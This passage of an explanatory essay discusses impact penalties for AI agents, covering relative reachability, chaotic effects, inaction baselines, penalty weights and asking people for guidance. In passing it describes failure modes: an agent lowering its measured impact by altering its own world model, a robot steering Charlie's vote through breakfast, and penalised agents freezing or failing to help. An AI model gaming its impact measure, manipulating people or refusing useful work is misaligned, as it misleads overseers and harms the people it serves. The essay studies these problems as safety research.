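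A penalty over exact states is useless in such a world. Suppose the robot could reach N states by doing nothing now, and any action replaces them all with N different ones. If delay doesn't count, relative reachability gives straightening a book a penalty of N/|S|, where |S| is the number of all states. Smashing a vase gets the same penalty, because the robot had only those N states to lose.

The reply is to protect broad abilities instead of exact states. "The blue vase is whole" describes a huge set of states, covering every kind of weather and every arrangement of air molecules. If the robot is 10 steps from the vase, the reachability of this set is about 0.90. Straightening a book leaves that value about the same, because the robot can still reach some states in the set, though not the same ones as before. Smashing the vase reduces it to 0, because the robot can no longer reach any of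 them.

This works only if the protected abilities don't depend on chaotic details. Lindner and colleagues note that even coarse features, such as the local weather, can respond to tiny disturbances. A very capable agent may also need to revise its features to predict better, and the designer then loses control over how coarse they are. Better prediction also gives the agent more reason to stay still, because it foresees more consequences of every ordinary movement. Limiting its foresight would be a poor remedy, since the agent needs foresight to avoid real damage.

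Effects that the agent deliberately causes through chaos also pose a dilemma. On AXRP, Krakovna said that if the penalty ignores such effects, the agent has a reason to achieve its aims through them, but penalising them also creates strange incentives. A robot might give Charlie apricots for breakfast instead of the biscuits Charlie wants, because it has worked out that this will change how Charlie votes. Krakovna tentatively suggested rewarding agents for behaving in ways people can understand.

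Another option is to count only predictable effects. In the comments on Armstrong's post, Donald Hobson argued that a robot needn't worry about accidentally causing a hurricane, because it is just as likely to prevent one. If the estimated chance of a hurricane is 1 per cent whether or not the robot crosses the room, the predicted impact is zero. If the robot finds a precise elbow twitch that raises the chance to 60 per cent, the predicted impact is 0.59, and the penalty applies. This is probably the best available answer to the dilemma, but it relies on the robot predicting honestly. Naiff and Goel warn that an agent could lower its measured impact by altering its own model of the world.

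### When keeping options open is the wrong aim

Sometimes the right action destroys options. If the owner is trapped in a burning room, the robot should break down the door, and a large enough reward for the rescue would outweigh the penalty. But a robot whose task is to vacuum the hall gets no reward for a rescue. It also gets no penalty for doing nothing, because the fire harms the owner in the inaction baseline too.

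Balogh builds a small world in which waiting is harmful. Somebody asks for water, the agent has two steps left to provide it, and the available water is poisoned. If the agent carries on with its own task for one step, it does no immediate harm but leaves too little time to replace the water and serve it, so it should replace the water at once. An impact penalty with an inaction baseline would not penalize the agent for missing the deadline, because the person also goes without water if the agent does nothing.

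Balogh's agent scores each action by the least harm it can still guarantee afterwards, so continuing its own task scores 0.2 out of 1 and replacing the water scores 1. Across 486 test episodes, agents with the full safeguards caused no avoidable harm. When Balogh removed the look-ahead, the agents sometimes failed to help when they could have. The result required a fixed list of harms and a correct model of a tiny world, and a reachability penalty was meant to work without either.

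A penalty can also prevent unexpected benefits. Lindner and colleagues imagine a factory controller that discovers a free way to remove carbon dioxide from the air. An impact penalty would discourage the controller from using it, because the measure doesn't distinguish good changes from bad ones.

Even with exact distances, designers must still supply the three things Lindner and colleagues list, which are a safe baseline, some notion of which effects are valuable, and the weight of the penalty. Lowering the weight from a high starting value can skip the safe range altogether. Suppose the robot is both useful and safe only at weights between 1.2 and 1.8. A designer who starts at 8 and keeps halving will try 2, where the robot does nothing, and then 1, where it does damage. Smaller steps help, but Naiff and Goel point out that people may not recognise when they have left the safe range, because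 the agent may foresee long-term effects that people don't.

Lindner and colleagues also suggest using a high penalty as a signal that the robot should ask a person for guidance. The penalty then only has to identify when to ask, and the person can judge whether breaking a door is right. This works for a robot that is about to move a bookcase in front of a storeroom, but not in the fire, where the owner may be the only person to ask and the robot can't safely wait for an answer.
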